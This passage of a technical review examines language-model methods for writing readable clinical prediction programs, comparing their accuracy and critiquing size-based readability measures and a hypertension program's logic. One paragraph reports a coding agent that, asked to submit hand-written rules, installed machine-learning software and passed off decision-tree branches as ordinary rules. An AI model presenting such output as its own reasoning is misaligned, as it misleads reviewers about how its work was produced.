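| MHL, 10 training cases | 75% | 0.623 | 0.60 | 0.533 |
| MHL with GPT-5.5, 1,000 training cases | 85% | 0.664 | 0.63 | 0.545 |
| LightGBM, 3,000 training cases | 50% | 0.688 | 0.50 | 0.688 |
| Call everyone positive | 100% | 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.500 |

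With ten cases, CORELS did slightly worse than chance and MHL slightly better. Roughly three-quarters of the difference in F1 comes from MHL flagging nearly twice as many people as CORELS. The probes don't explain MHL's score, which was also 0.623 with both of them switched off.

Xu and colleagues know about this problem. LightGBM, a black-box model that combines many decision trees, classified everyone as positive when it had ten training cases, and they mark its score of 0.667 as a failure. Yet GPT-5.5, the best of the seven language model configurations they tried for MHL on UK Biobank, scored 0.664 with a specificity of 0.192, meaning that it flagged about four in five of the people who did not have depression.

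MHL's results on a private critical care database are more convincing. With ten training cases, its accuracy was 0.641, compared with 0.582 for the next best method. This advantage is plausible because a language model has already learned something about which measurements indicate danger before it is given any patient data.

Xu and colleagues also trained on unbalanced data, with up to 50 cases of one class for each case of the other. Most competing models predicted the common class for nearly everyone, while MHL usually did not. But the competing models had to use a fixed cutoff of 0.5, with no correction for the imbalance. A developer would normally lower the cutoff when positive cases are rare, so this test exaggerates MHL's advantage.

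### Revising the rules when the features change

A hospital may stop recording data that its model uses. In 2016 an international consensus changed the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The older SIRS criteria describe signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heartbeat, and the newer SOFA criteria measure how badly the organs are failing. Xu and colleagues simulated a hospital that switches from SIRS to SOFA and has only 40 patients with the new measurements.

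MHL deletes its notes on the old features and runs both probes on the new ones. The language model then rewrites the old program to fit the new features, and the usual rounds of revision follow. A reviewer can compare the two programs line by line to see what replaced each SIRS rule, which would be much harder with a retrained neural network.

In this experiment, revising the readable program made the change easier to review, but the revised program was no more accurate than one that MHL wrote from scratch using the same 40 patients (0.589 against 0.591). Its F1 was higher (0.685 against 0.665) because it flagged more people. Its sensitivity was also higher (0.891 against 0.812), but its specificity was lower (0.287 against 0.370). Carrying over earlier training helped the black-box models much more. A simple neural network reached an accuracy of 0.655 after updating, compared with 0.576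 from scratch.

### CLIPPER: one rule at a time

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) have a language model write one rule in each round. Their system, CLIPPER, is based on SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, but gets each new rule from the language model instead of searching for one. Both systems use boosting, which gives more weight to training cases that the existing rules get wrong.

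In each round, CLIPPER draws up to 100 training cases, favoring the heavier ones, and shows them to the language model with their labels. The model writes one rule, usually a few conditions joined by "and". CLIPPER then tests the rule on the entire training set. If p is the total weight of the positive cases that the rule covers, and q the total weight of the negative cases it covers, the rule is worth this many points:

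α = ½ ln[(p + ε) / (q + ε)], where ε = 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of training cases, and ε is a small correction that avoids division by zero. A patient's score is a starting value plus the points from every rule that applies to them. The program predicts the condition if the score is above zero.

Take an invented training set of 100 patients, 20 of whom have resistant hypertension. One round goes like this:

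1. Every patient starts with a weight of 0.01. The starting value comes from the same formula, with everyone covered: p = 0.20, q = 0.80 and ε = 0.005, which gives −0.68. A patient whom no rule covers is therefore negative.
2. CLIPPER adjusts the weights to about 0.0248 for each patient with the condition and 0.0063 for each of the others, so that the two groups count about equally.
3. The language model proposes "at least two visits while on four or more drugs", which covers 12 of the 20 patients with the condition and 8 of the 80 without it. This gives p = 0.297 and q = 0.050.
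4. CLIPPER accepts a rule only if √p − √q is larger than it would be for a rule that covered everyone, with the two classes taken in either order. Here the rule gets 0.32 and the bar is below 0.01, so it passes.
5. The rule earns α = ½ ln(0.302/0.055) = 0.85 points. A patient it covers scores −0.68 + 0.85 = 0.17 and is positive.
6. CLIPPER multiplies the weights of the 12 patients it caught by 0.43 and those of the 8 false alarms by 2.33, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Each patient with the condition whom the rule missed now weighs 2.3 times as much as one it caught, so the next sample will probably include more of them.

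The weights depend on the rules already in the program, so the same rule could get different points in a later round. The 0.85 therefore does not measure how strongly four drugs indicate the disease.

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight public data sets covering subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and stroke. On the seven larger sets, with 1,200 training cases, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4% when both were limited to 100 cases per round. SLIPPER's error fell to 22.0% when it searched all the training data, and CLIPPER's fell to 21.7% when its prompt also listed the best single condition for each feature. The median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the settings and the amount of training data.

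Building the program rule by rule in a loop affected the error more than the choice of language model did. With 1,200 training cases, asking for the whole program at once gave an error of 24.8%, while the equivalent method that built it rule by rule gave 22.4%. With 250 training cases, switching among six language models changed the error by at most 1.5 percentage points.

To test whether the language model used its background knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the data with meaningless codes. With 250 training cases, average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, so the names help, but most of CLIPPER's accuracy comes from the data. The test provides little evidence about medical knowledge, because stroke was the only clinical data set, and error there fell slightly without the names. Even that fall may mean nothing, since a program that never predicted a stroke would have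 an error of 4.9%. CORELS had that same error on the stroke data, with no visible variation over ten runs.

A language model can also write rules that the older searches cannot, such as text patterns that extract a number from a doctor's note. On 1,120 values such as sodium, age and heart rate, rules from a small, cheap model reached an F1 of 93.7%, while rules that the researchers wrote with a much stronger model reached 95.3%. Readable programs often get their features from such rules. One rule returns "Female" whenever a note contains "woman", "female" or "girl", so it could return the wrong sex for a man whose note calls his daughter a girl.

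Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, with instructions to submit a short list of if-then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an OpenAI model called Sol installed existing machine-learning software. In one of these, it trained a decision tree and copied out the branches as rules, which looked like any other readable program. When the researchers explicitly banned this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, so the shortcut had produced better programs. Rules from a decision tree are acceptable, but the only reason for them is that they fitted the training data. If a language model then adds a medical comment to such a rule, a reader could easily think the medical reason came first.

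### AgentScore: one point per rule

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues restrict the program's form more tightly than the other language model methods do. Their system, AgentScore, produces checklists in which every rule is worth one point, and the checklist flags anyone who scores at least N of the M possible points. They cite a 1979 finding that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones.

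The language model proposes rules in a limited vocabulary that includes thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short "and/or" combinations. It can therefore suggest that a decline or a ratio matters even if no one has prepared a column for it. Ordinary software then rejects proposals that break the format, fail a statistical screen or repeat other rules, and builds the checklist from the rest.

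One of the published examples predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value:

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV₁ at least 15% below the best of the past five years | 1 |
| FEV₁ of 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV₁ of 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

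Each rule is worth one point, and two points mean high risk. A patient with an FEV₁ of 30% or less meets both the 30% rule and the 50% rule, so that measurement alone makes them high-risk. A reader can work this out from the checklist but can't tell what period the prediction covers. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call the checklist a one-year score in their text and a three-year score in the table's caption.

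On eight prediction tasks from two intensive care databases, AgentScore did better than earlier methods for generating scores, and its AUROC was comparable to that of more flexible interpretable models. It also ranked patients better than established guideline scores on two further tasks with external validation. A checklist of this kind cannot multiply a score by 0.45, so AgentScore could not have produced the hypertension program's potassium step as written.

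### Whether readability costs accuracy

The hypertension program ranked patients slightly less well than a random forest. The tests by Xu and colleagues show a larger cost on one data set than on the other. These are the accuracies with 3,000 training cases:

| Model | UK Biobank, depression | Critical care |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (black-box model) | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (sum of one curve per feature, sometimes with pairs) | 0.652 | 0.739 |
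| CORELS (rule list) | 0.598 | 0.713 |
| MHL (program by a language model) | 0.561 | 0.705 |

CORELS was 9 points less accurate than LightGBM on the blood data but less than 4 points less accurate on the critical care data, possibly because many substances in the blood each carry a little information about depression, and a short program can't include most of them. Critical care records contain facts that are informative on their own. This would fit Rudin's claim that simple models do well when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts.

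Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the search method, not from readability. MHL's programs can express any rule list, so MHL could have produced the more accurate lists that CORELS found, but it didn't find them. A developer who reports that a readable program does worse than a black-box model may only have shown that one search method did worse. Kumar and colleagues' results can't settle whether readability itself reduces accuracy, because they compared CLIPPER with other rule and tree learners and not with a large black-box model.

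With data from ten critical care patients, MHL was the most accurate method, but several others were more accurate with 1,000 or more. Readable programs written by a language model therefore look most useful for rare conditions, or for hospitals that can label only a few charts.

### Many programs fit equally well

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how very different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains the models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest possible error.

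Rudin uses the effect to argue for interpretable models. If many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, there is a good chance that at least one is short enough to read. This makes it reasonable to look for a readable model before settling for a black box, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. On the UK Biobank data, none of the methods Xu and colleagues tried found a short program close to LightGBM.

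The same effect weakens the case for believing any particular readable program, because accuracy alone can't single one out if many short programs are good. The seven language model configurations that Xu and colleagues tried on UK Biobank produced programs with F1 scores between 0.636 and 0.664, but specificity ranged from 0.192 to 0.497. Out of 1,000 people without depression, one program would flag 808 and another 503, though a hospital comparing F1 scores might consider them interchangeable.

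With 1,000 test patients, an accuracy near 50% or 60% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between programs may reflect which patients happened to be in the test set. The language model also adds randomness, so a developer who runs CLIPPER twice on the same data may get different rules.

The potassium step's presence in the final hypertension program is therefore weak evidence that the step is medically right. An equally accurate program might leave it out and give the invented patient a different score. Developers could narrow the choice by requiring that additional high readings never lower a score, or by asking doctors to choose among several programs of similar accuracy. The loops that Aldeia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use already store every version, but each version is an edit of the one before, so the versions are probably more alike than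 programs from separate runs. Someone judging the hypertension program could ask its makers to run the loop several more times and report how many of the good programs contain a potassium step, and whether it raises or lowers the score.

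## Measuring readability by the size of the program

A developer with several programs of similar accuracy will usually want the most readable one. Reading them all takes time, and two readers may disagree, so researchers usually count each program's parts, using a measure such as model size, and treat the smallest program as the most readable.

### Why researchers count parts

The size of a program is easy to measure. Aldeia and colleagues compared seven methods on six tasks (three conditions, each with two kinds of label) and ran each method 50 times per task, which produced about 2,100 models. They read only a few of these and relied on size for the rest, though they call it an imperfect measure.

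A count is also repeatable, since two people who apply the same counting rule to the same code get the same number. A search procedure can minimize it too, because software can measure every candidate formula, even when there are too many for a doctor to rate. In *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, for example, Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025) ran the symbolic regression system Brush with 500 candidate formulas over 100 generations, or about 50,000 candidates per run.

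Length was a criterion in clinical work before language models wrote programs. Chan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Imbalanced target prediction with pattern discovery on clinical data repositories*, tried a randomized decision tree on records of lung surgery patients. They ruled the method out because the tree ran to 228 lines, which clinicians could not feasibly interpret. They wanted models short enough for people to digest, but did not specify a maximum length.

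### The usual counts

Researchers use several counts, and they give very different numbers for the same program:

| Count | What it includes | Hypertension program |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Each if-then statement | 8 |
| Conditions per rule | The tests inside each statement | 1 or 2 |
| Operations | Comparisons, additions, multiplications and the cap | 19 |
| Decision tree nodes | Each test and each end point | Not applicable, because the program is not a tree |
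| Syntax-tree nodes | The elements into which Python breaks up the code | 124, if every node counts |

Even the number of rules depends on what the rule language allows. Chan and colleagues' models flag a patient who matches a set share of the listed facts. One of their illustrations predicts bleeding from any two of three facts: an earlier procedure to open the heart's arteries, abnormal hemoglobin and an abnormal result on a test for inflammation. This is one rule in their notation, but it takes three, one for each pair, in a language where a rule applies only if all its conditions hold. A rule based on any five of ten facts would take 252 such rules, although a doctor can apply it by ticking a list.

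Some measures give certain parts more weight than others. Brush calculates what its makers call linear complexity:

C(n) = c(n) + the sum of C(a) over all the inputs a of n

Here n is a node of the formula, such as a plus sign, and c(n) is a fixed weight for that type of node. The calculation starts at the top of the formula and works down, adding up all the weights. Cava Lab's *Brush C++ API* gives addition and subtraction a weight of 3, multiplication 4, division 5, a constant 2 and a feature 3. Systolic minus diastolic pressure has a complexity of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Heart rate divided by systolic pressure also has three nodes, but its complexity is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11.

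Nobody derived these weights from experiments with readers. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues describe them as arbitrarily defined and suggest that developers could adjust them. Brush also records other measures. One program in Cava Lab's *Working with Programs* has a size of 25, a linear complexity of 34 and a "complexity" of 250.

### One line as a syntax tree

Before Python runs a program, it breaks the code up into a tree of elements. Take the line of the hypertension program that deals with mean diastolic pressure:

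`if mean_diastolic > 80: prob += 0.07`

Python turns it into this tree:

- an "if" statement
  - a comparison
    - the name `mean_diastolic`
      - a marker that the program reads this value
    - the symbol `>`
    - the number 80
  - an update to a variable
    - the name `prob`
      - a marker that the program stores this value
    - the symbol `+`
    - the number 0.07

That makes 11 nodes. The two markers tell a human reader nothing new, so someone could reasonably leave them out and get 9. Someone else might treat `>` and `+` as part of the comparison and the update, which leaves 7. Counting the whole program by hand under each convention, along with the FEAT model that Aldeia and colleagues print beside it as Python code, gives these totals:

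| Convention | The line | GPT-4o program | FEAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node | 11 | 124 | 103 |
| Without the read and store markers | 9 | 101 | 84 |
| Also without operator symbols | 7 | 80 | 66 |

Small choices of style also change the node count. The program subtracts points with `prob += -0.16`, but `prob -= 0.16` would do the same thing with two fewer nodes. GPT-4o's unedited drafts look up each feature in a table, as `row['mean_diastolic']`, which raises the line's count from 11 to 14. The program mentions features ten times, so using these lookups throughout would add 30 nodes without changing any patient's score.

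### Where the published sizes come from

Aldeia and colleagues report a size of 59 for the GPT-4o program, 44 for FEAT's model and 5,539 for the random forest. None of the conventions above gives 59. They loaded each function into Python's syntax-tree library and counted the nodes, but they don't say which nodes they included. They also tidied the program before printing it, so the printed version may not be the one they measured.

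The researchers can't have counted every node, because the same table also lists a size of 8 for a program that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt, without feedback. A Python function that returns its one input unchanged already has seven nodes, which would leave one for all the medical logic. Readers who need the exact counting convention could look for it in the released code.

A bigger problem is that the paper measures the size of each type of model in different units. It counts the nodes in a decision tree and, for a random forest, the nodes in all the trees. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, it counts features and arithmetic operations. For FEAT it counts operations, constants and features, and for GPT-4o's programs it counts syntax-tree nodes. The rule about diastolic pressure would count as three nodes in a decision tree (one test and two end points), about six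 parts in FEAT and up to 11 syntax-tree nodes in Python.

The GPT-4o program is 34% larger than FEAT's model by the published figures, but only about 20% larger by the hand counts, which use the same units for both. If each test in the forest became a Python "if" statement and each end point a "return", a tree node would take about four syntax-tree nodes on average. The forest would then have around 22,000 syntax-tree nodes, nearly 180 times as many as the program's 124. By the published figures, it is 94 times as large. The forest is too large to read by either measure, so the choice of units matters only when comparing the program with FEAT's model.

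A total node count also needs context, such as the number of trees it covers. The researchers tried forests of 100 to 2,100 trees, so the trees in this forest average at most 55 nodes each. By the published numbers, a typical tree in the black-box model is smaller than the readable program.

Aldeia, Romano and colleagues avoid the problem of units by converting every model to a Brush-style formula before counting its nodes. Even with a common unit, though, some differences are too small to matter. They report that Brush's models were significantly smaller than decision trees on one task, but the averages were 62 and 64 nodes, and a doctor would probably not notice the difference.

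### Small programs that do less

The prompt for the program of size 8 included the detailed definition of resistant hypertension. The program's AUROC on the held-out patients was 0.93, almost the same as the final program's 0.94, but its AUPRC was only 0.71, compared with 0.85. Aldeia and colleagues call it oversimplified. It may well be easier to read than the final program, so its lower AUPRC does not count against size as a measure of readability, but knowing a program's size is of little use without also knowing its accuracy.

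Larger programs didn't reliably perform better. Without the definition or any feedback, GPT-4o wrote a program of size 68 that had an AUPRC of 0.61. With feedback but still without the definition, it wrote one of size 57 that had an AUPRC of 0.86, slightly above the worked example's score. When the researchers tuned that program's constants, its AUPRC fell to 0.74 and its reported size stayed at 57.

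Tuning can change a program's meaning without changing its size, because size is a count of parts and doesn't depend on the values of the numbers. The worked example has a reported size of 59 before and after tuning, although tuning turned one of its additions into a subtraction. A reader would care more about that change than about the difference between a size of 57 and a size of 59.

### Hidden preprocessing

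Program size counts each feature as one name, however much code it took to compute. The hypertension program has about 20 short lines, but this excludes the code that computes the number of high readings while on three drugs. That code has to match readings to prescriptions and count the drugs, and some pills combine two. Whether such a pill counts as one drug or two can decide if a patient gets the 0.31 points, and a reader can't tell from the program how it is counted.

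The definition in GPT-4o's prompt requires high readings on three or more drugs. The feature list counts readings on three drugs separately from readings on four or more, so the three-drug feature apparently excludes the latter. A doctor who reads only the program could easily assume from the feature's name that it includes them.

The length of this hidden code is rarely measured, but Kumar and colleagues did so for CLIPPER. In one setting, its code for extracting a single value from doctors' notes had a median length of 81.5 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. Using such a value would add one name and one threshold to a model, but the code that extracts it was about four times as long as the whole hypertension program.

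A size penalty can make this worse by rewarding models that use ready-made features. *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) compared symbolic regression systems on data generated from known formulas. In one task, the formula used five variables, x₁ to x₅, and the data also included noisy, ready-made versions of its parts. A system had to ignore these extra features to recover the exact formula.

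At the easiest level, two systems found a perfect solution in every run. At the hardest level, none did, and the best model included three of the noisy shortcuts. One of them, x₁₀, stood for 0.23·x₃·x₄·x₅, so a single variable replaced seven nodes. De Franca and colleagues observe that the systems favored simpler formulas even when this added noise.

Replacing several readable lines with a feature called "risk score" from another hospital department's software would shorten a program, but the doctor would understand less of it. Developers could limit this problem by reporting the length of the preprocessing code next to the size of the program, and by defining every feature in terms that someone could check against a patient's chart.

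### Nesting and strange variables

The order in which a reader has to work through the parts also matters. De Franca and colleagues point out that f(x) + h(x)·g(x), which has eight nodes, can be easier to reason about than f(g(h(x))), which has four. A reader can consider the pieces of the longer formula separately, but has to follow a change in x through all three functions of the shorter one.

Rules with exceptions to exceptions have the same problem. Suppose a program flags patients on four drugs, unless their blood pressure is controlled, except where the controlled readings all come from one clinic. It has only three conditions, but the third matters only for patients who meet the first two. By contrast, a reader can check each rule in a flat list of six point-scoring rules without remembering the others, then add up the points.

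Aldeia, Romano and colleagues used Brush to train a program to reproduce the high-risk group of the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, a bedside score that adds points for breathing rate, heart rate, diastolic pressure and age. The program has 62 nodes, an AUPRC of 0.92 and several levels of nested conditions. It tests age in three places, with thresholds of 69, 70 and 71, and a reader has to work out which one applies to a given patient. The last branch divides a constant by the patient's oxygen saturation, which the original score does not use. The researchers think this may be an artifact.

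The researchers trained another program to identify patients with high values of a simplified Modified Early Warning Score. It has 68 nodes and takes the logarithm of the breathing rate. They call it simpler than the score because it combines vital signs that the score treats separately. A nurse with a printed chart might find the score simpler, since it requires looking up four values and adding whole numbers, while the program requires a calculator.

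FEAT's model of resistant hypertension is smaller than GPT-4o's program by every count above, but some of its variables are harder to explain. Its six features include the patient's highest recorded calcium level, the standard deviation of the number of visits while on two drugs, and the number of times "hypertension" appears in the notes after software has excluded certain negated mentions. Most of the GPT-4o program's features are close to the textbook definition of the disease, so a doctor could easily find the larger program more readable.

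### Experiments with people

Experiments partly support measuring readability by size. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people on decision trees, logistic regression models and neural networks. Participants worked out a model's output for a given input, then again after a small change to that input. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were better at simulating a model with two features than one with eight.

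Slack and colleagues counted the operations needed for a particular input, which can be fewer than the model contains. The invented patient requires 15 of the hypertension program's 19 operations: nine comparisons, four additions, the cap and one multiplication. This count suits simulatability well because it measures the work a person does to get an answer.

Other experiments suggest that readability depends on a model's format as well as its size. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with models in different formats. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or written rules. A developer might therefore help readers more by printing a program as a table than by removing a rule from it.

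Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the kind of complexity in sets of rules. People used the rules to work out an answer, check a suggested one, or decide whether a change in the input would change the answer. Newly defined concepts, which a reader has to learn before using them in other rules, affected performance more than repeated variables did. Simply counting the parts of a program misses this difference. The result also suggests that shortening a program by naming a combination of conditions may make it harder to read, since the reader has to remember what the name means.

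People don't always find shorter rules more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers on how plausible they found different rules. The workers had no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones. Extra details may make a rule sound more like a description of a real case, even though each added condition means the rule covers fewer cases. This result is compatible with the finding that more operations lead to more mistakes, because that finding is about comprehension rather than plausibility. But a developer can't assume that cutting conditions will make doctors more likely to accept a program.

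None of these experiments tested clinicians on programs for their own patients. *SRBench++* comes closer to expert judgment, though with only one expert. In its real-world track, symbolic regression systems predicted COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. A specialist in infectious diseases then rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for each system's best models. The final score combined this rating with accuracy and a simplicity score:

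simplicity = −log₅(s), rounded to one decimal place

Here s is the number of nodes after software has simplified the formula. A formula has to be five times as large to lose one point. Scores are rounded, so every size from 52 to 60 scores −2.5, which sensibly avoids rewarding tiny differences. At their published sizes, the scores of GPT-4o's program and FEAT's model would differ by only 0.1 points.

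The expert rating adds information that a count can't, such as whether a formula makes sense for an epidemic. The winning system produced a fairly simple linear model with one interaction, which de Franca and colleagues describe as plausible. But the expert could see each model's accuracy and simplicity scores and which system produced it while rating it, so the trust rating is not an independent check on size. The expert also co-wrote the paper, and a second specialist might have given different ratings. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert finds it hard to compare many models and must first decide what "interpretable" means.

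*Beyond Size-Based Metrics* (2025) argues that the number of terms and the depth of a formula often fail to reflect how hard it is to analyze. It proposes measuring the difficulty of one task instead, which is working out how a change in a single feature affects the output overall. In the hypertension program, this is easy for high readings on two drugs, which appear in only one rule. It is harder for mean diastolic pressure, which appears in two rules, once to add points and once as part of the final multiplication. A reader has to check both rules and also know the patient's systolic pressure.

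### What size can be used for

Size is most useful for comparing versions of the same program. If the developers deleted the potassium step, the full count would fall from 124 to 106. The features, language and counting convention would stay the same, so the 18-node drop would reflect a real reduction in what a doctor has to read. Size also works as a penalty during a search, as in CORELS, and as a rough way to screen out models that nobody could read, like the forest.

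The sizes of FEAT's model (44) and GPT-4o's program (59) don't establish that FEAT's model is more interpretable, because they are in different units and neither includes the preprocessing. A small size also doesn't show that doctors understand a program or that its rules are medically correct.

An average size is also a poor guide to the size of the program a hospital would install. Kumar and colleagues describe CLIPPER's typical rule sets as well within the range that people can inspect, and cite an earlier case study for this. In one setting with 2,000 training cases, the median was 10.5 rules and the mean was 17.4, but individual rule sets had from 1 to 74. A hospital should ask for the size of its own program, the method used to count it, and the code that computes the features.

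## Reading the program line by line

Inspection means reading a program to judge it, without running it. It works best in a fixed order, because some questions depend on others. For example, nobody can judge whether a step moves the score in the right direction before knowing what its feature counts. A workable order is:

1. Find out what each feature counts and over what period.
2. Work out whether each step raises or lowers the score, and compare that with what a doctor would expect.
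3. Check each threshold against the clinical one, and find its unit.
4. Look for steps that overlap, exclude each other or depend on an earlier total.
5. Calculate the highest and lowest possible scores, for everyone and for the groups that matter most.
6. Compare the names, comments and published descriptions with the code.

Aldeia and colleagues print GPT-4o's program next to a Python version of FEAT's model but discuss only a few of the lines. Most of the findings below come from applying the six steps to the printed code, not from their paper, and readers can check them with a calculator.

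### What the features count

The first rule of the GPT-4o program checks for two or more high blood pressure readings while the patient was on three drugs. The feature is a total for the patient's whole record, which can cover ten years, so two high readings eight years apart count as much as two in one month. It also has none of the limits that experts applied. The expert-written rule that La Cava and colleagues used required high blood pressure at two out of five consecutive visits, after at least 30 days on three classes of drug. The physicians who labeled the charts also looked for other explanations, such as missed pills, low doses or acute illness.

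Totals also grow with time. A patient who visits often will reach "more than five high readings" sooner than an equally ill patient who rarely comes in.

The mean pressures have a similar problem because they average every reading on file, including any from before treatment. If a patient's fourth drug brought her pressure down last year, her mean may still be above 140.

### Two steps that lower the score

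Tuning changed all eight of the program's weights:

| Step | GPT-4o's constant | Tuned constant |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more high readings on three drugs | +0.4 | +0.31 |
| Two or more visits on four or more drugs | +0.4 | +0.28 |
| Mean diastolic pressure above 80 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| Mean systolic pressure above 140 | +0.1 | +0.12 |
| More than five high readings on two drugs | +0.1 | −0.16 |
| More than five high readings on three drugs | +0.1 | +0.02 |
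| Potassium supplement and low potassium diagnosis | × 0.5 | × 0.45 |
| Low mean pressures | × 0.5 | × 0.77 |

Aldeia and colleagues describe the tuned constants as close to the originals, which is fair for all but the one that changed sign. A patient with a mean blood pressure of 146 over 84, three high readings while on three drugs and five while on two drugs scores 0.50. One more high reading while on two drugs would lower her score to 0.34, so a hospital with a cutoff of 0.4 would flag her after five such readings but not after six.

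The potassium step removes more than half of the score, although low potassium is itself a reason to screen for primary aldosteronism. Aldeia and colleagues suspect sampling bias but don't explain how it arose. It may have arisen because 100 of the 899 training patients were selected by expert rules for resistant hypertension or for hypertension with low potassium, rather than at random. If many of those with low potassium did not have resistant hypertension, lowering their scores would improve the ranking in this sample. Reading the code can't show whether it would do the same for other patients.

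The program's earlier drafts give another reason for doubt. GPT-4o's second draft halved the score of anyone *without* a potassium prescription, and also of anyone with a mean diastolic pressure below 75. It missed 84% of the cases. The next draft halved the score of patients *with* a potassium prescription and a low potassium diagnosis. A step based on medical knowledge would be unlikely to reverse between drafts, so this one looks more like a reaction to the error reports.

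### Thresholds and their units

The program's rule and the definition of a high reading both use 140 for systolic pressure. For diastolic pressure, the rule uses 80, but a high reading starts at 90. Someone whose diastolic pressure is always 85 therefore gets points for high pressure without ever having a high diastolic reading. There may be a good reason for the lower threshold, but the code doesn't include one.

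FEAT's model adds to the score if the patient's highest calcium level is at least 10.15. La Cava and colleagues give the threshold as "greater than 10.1" in their text and round it to 10 in their diagram. If a laboratory reports calcium to one decimal place, the first two versions are equivalent, because 10.2 is the lowest value that meets either threshold. The diagram's version would also include 10.1.

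The code doesn't include the unit, which is milligrams per deciliter. Many hospitals outside the United States measure calcium in millimoles per liter, where the threshold of 10.15 becomes about 2.53. If one of them installed the program unchanged, no patient would reach 10.15, and the rule would stop working without an error message.

*Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic‑Gated Operators* (2025) proposes building thresholds with units into the formula as switches called "gates". Training sets the position and steepness of each gate, so it can be a sharp cutoff or a gradual change. A reviewer can compare each learned threshold directly with a clinical one. La Cava and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of restricting the search to familiar thresholds, such as a systolic pressure of 130 instead of 128.6, or using the laboratory's own upper limit for calcium.

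### How the steps combine

Some of the GPT-4o program's steps cannot apply to the same patient. The last step lowers the score if the mean pressure is below 130 over 75, so it never applies to a patient who has gained points for a high mean. Other steps overlap. A patient with more than five high readings on three drugs has already gained 0.31 points for having two high readings, and the additional readings add only 0.02.

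The positive amounts add up to 0.80, so the line that caps the score at 1.0 never has any effect. It did before tuning, when the amounts added up to 1.2. The tuning was meant to raise AUPRC, which depends only on the order of the patients, so nothing kept the scores spread out up to 1. The lowest possible score is −0.16, although a probability can't be negative.

The highest possible score for particular groups is more revealing:

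| Group of patients | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 |
| At least two high readings on three drugs, but fewer than two visits on four | 0.52 |
| At least two visits on four drugs, but fewer than two high readings on three | 0.47 |
| Mean pressure below 130 over 75 | 0.47 |
| Potassium supplement and low potassium diagnosis | 0.36 |

A programmer might well choose 0.5 as the cutoff for a variable called "prob". The system would then never flag patients who qualify only through visits on four or more drugs, however high their blood pressure, even though those visits alone meet the definition in GPT-4o's prompt.

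With any cutoff above 0.36, the system would also never flag a patient who is on a potassium supplement and has a low potassium diagnosis. Aldeia and colleagues developed separate programs for hypertension with low potassium, and running one of those as well might catch these patients. A hospital that installed only the program for resistant hypertension could miss a group that the screening guidelines name.

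### A score that cannot reach one half

FEAT's model adds up its points and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(3.96 − s))

A patient who meets all five yes-or-no conditions gets 1.33 + 0.95 + 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.40 = 3.59 points. The sixth feature, which measures how much the number of visits on two drugs varies from year to year, can only lower this total. The highest possible score is therefore 1 / (1 + e^0.37), or about 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag no patients.

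La Cava and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.40 for the original model in 2023, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the printed version, a patient who fails just one of the five conditions scores at most 0.32. To reach 0.40, a patient must meet all five and have almost no variation in the sixth feature. Yet La Cava and colleagues report that the cutoff caught 82% of cases in the training data and 62% among randomly chosen test patients. It is hard to see how so many could meet these requirements, which include more than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes and a raised calcium level.

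The printed program and the reported results therefore don't seem to match. The text of the 2023 paper lists the same six weights but not the 3.96, so that number may have changed when the researchers rewrote the model in Python. The original may instead have put the visit feature on a different scale. An error in the 3.96 wouldn't affect AUROC or AUPRC because it wouldn't change the order of the patients. Anyone who wants to use the model should ask for the original code before choosing a cutoff.

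### Names and comments

In the GPT-4o program, the comment next to −0.16 still gives the value before tuning, "0.1", so a reader who skims the comments will get the direction of that step wrong.

In the FEAT program, the variable called "logit" holds the final score, which is already a probability. In statistics, a logit is the value before conversion to a probability, so a programmer who trusted the name might convert the score again. Every patient would then score between 0.50 and 0.60, and a cutoff of 0.5 would flag all of them.

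The rule with the largest weight in FEAT's model is similarly ambiguous. La Cava and colleagues describe it as more than one visit while on "three or more" drugs, but in the Python version the feature is named for three drugs only, and a separate feature covers four or more. If the name is accurate, a patient who went straight from two drugs to four would get no points from this rule.

### Following up the calcium rule

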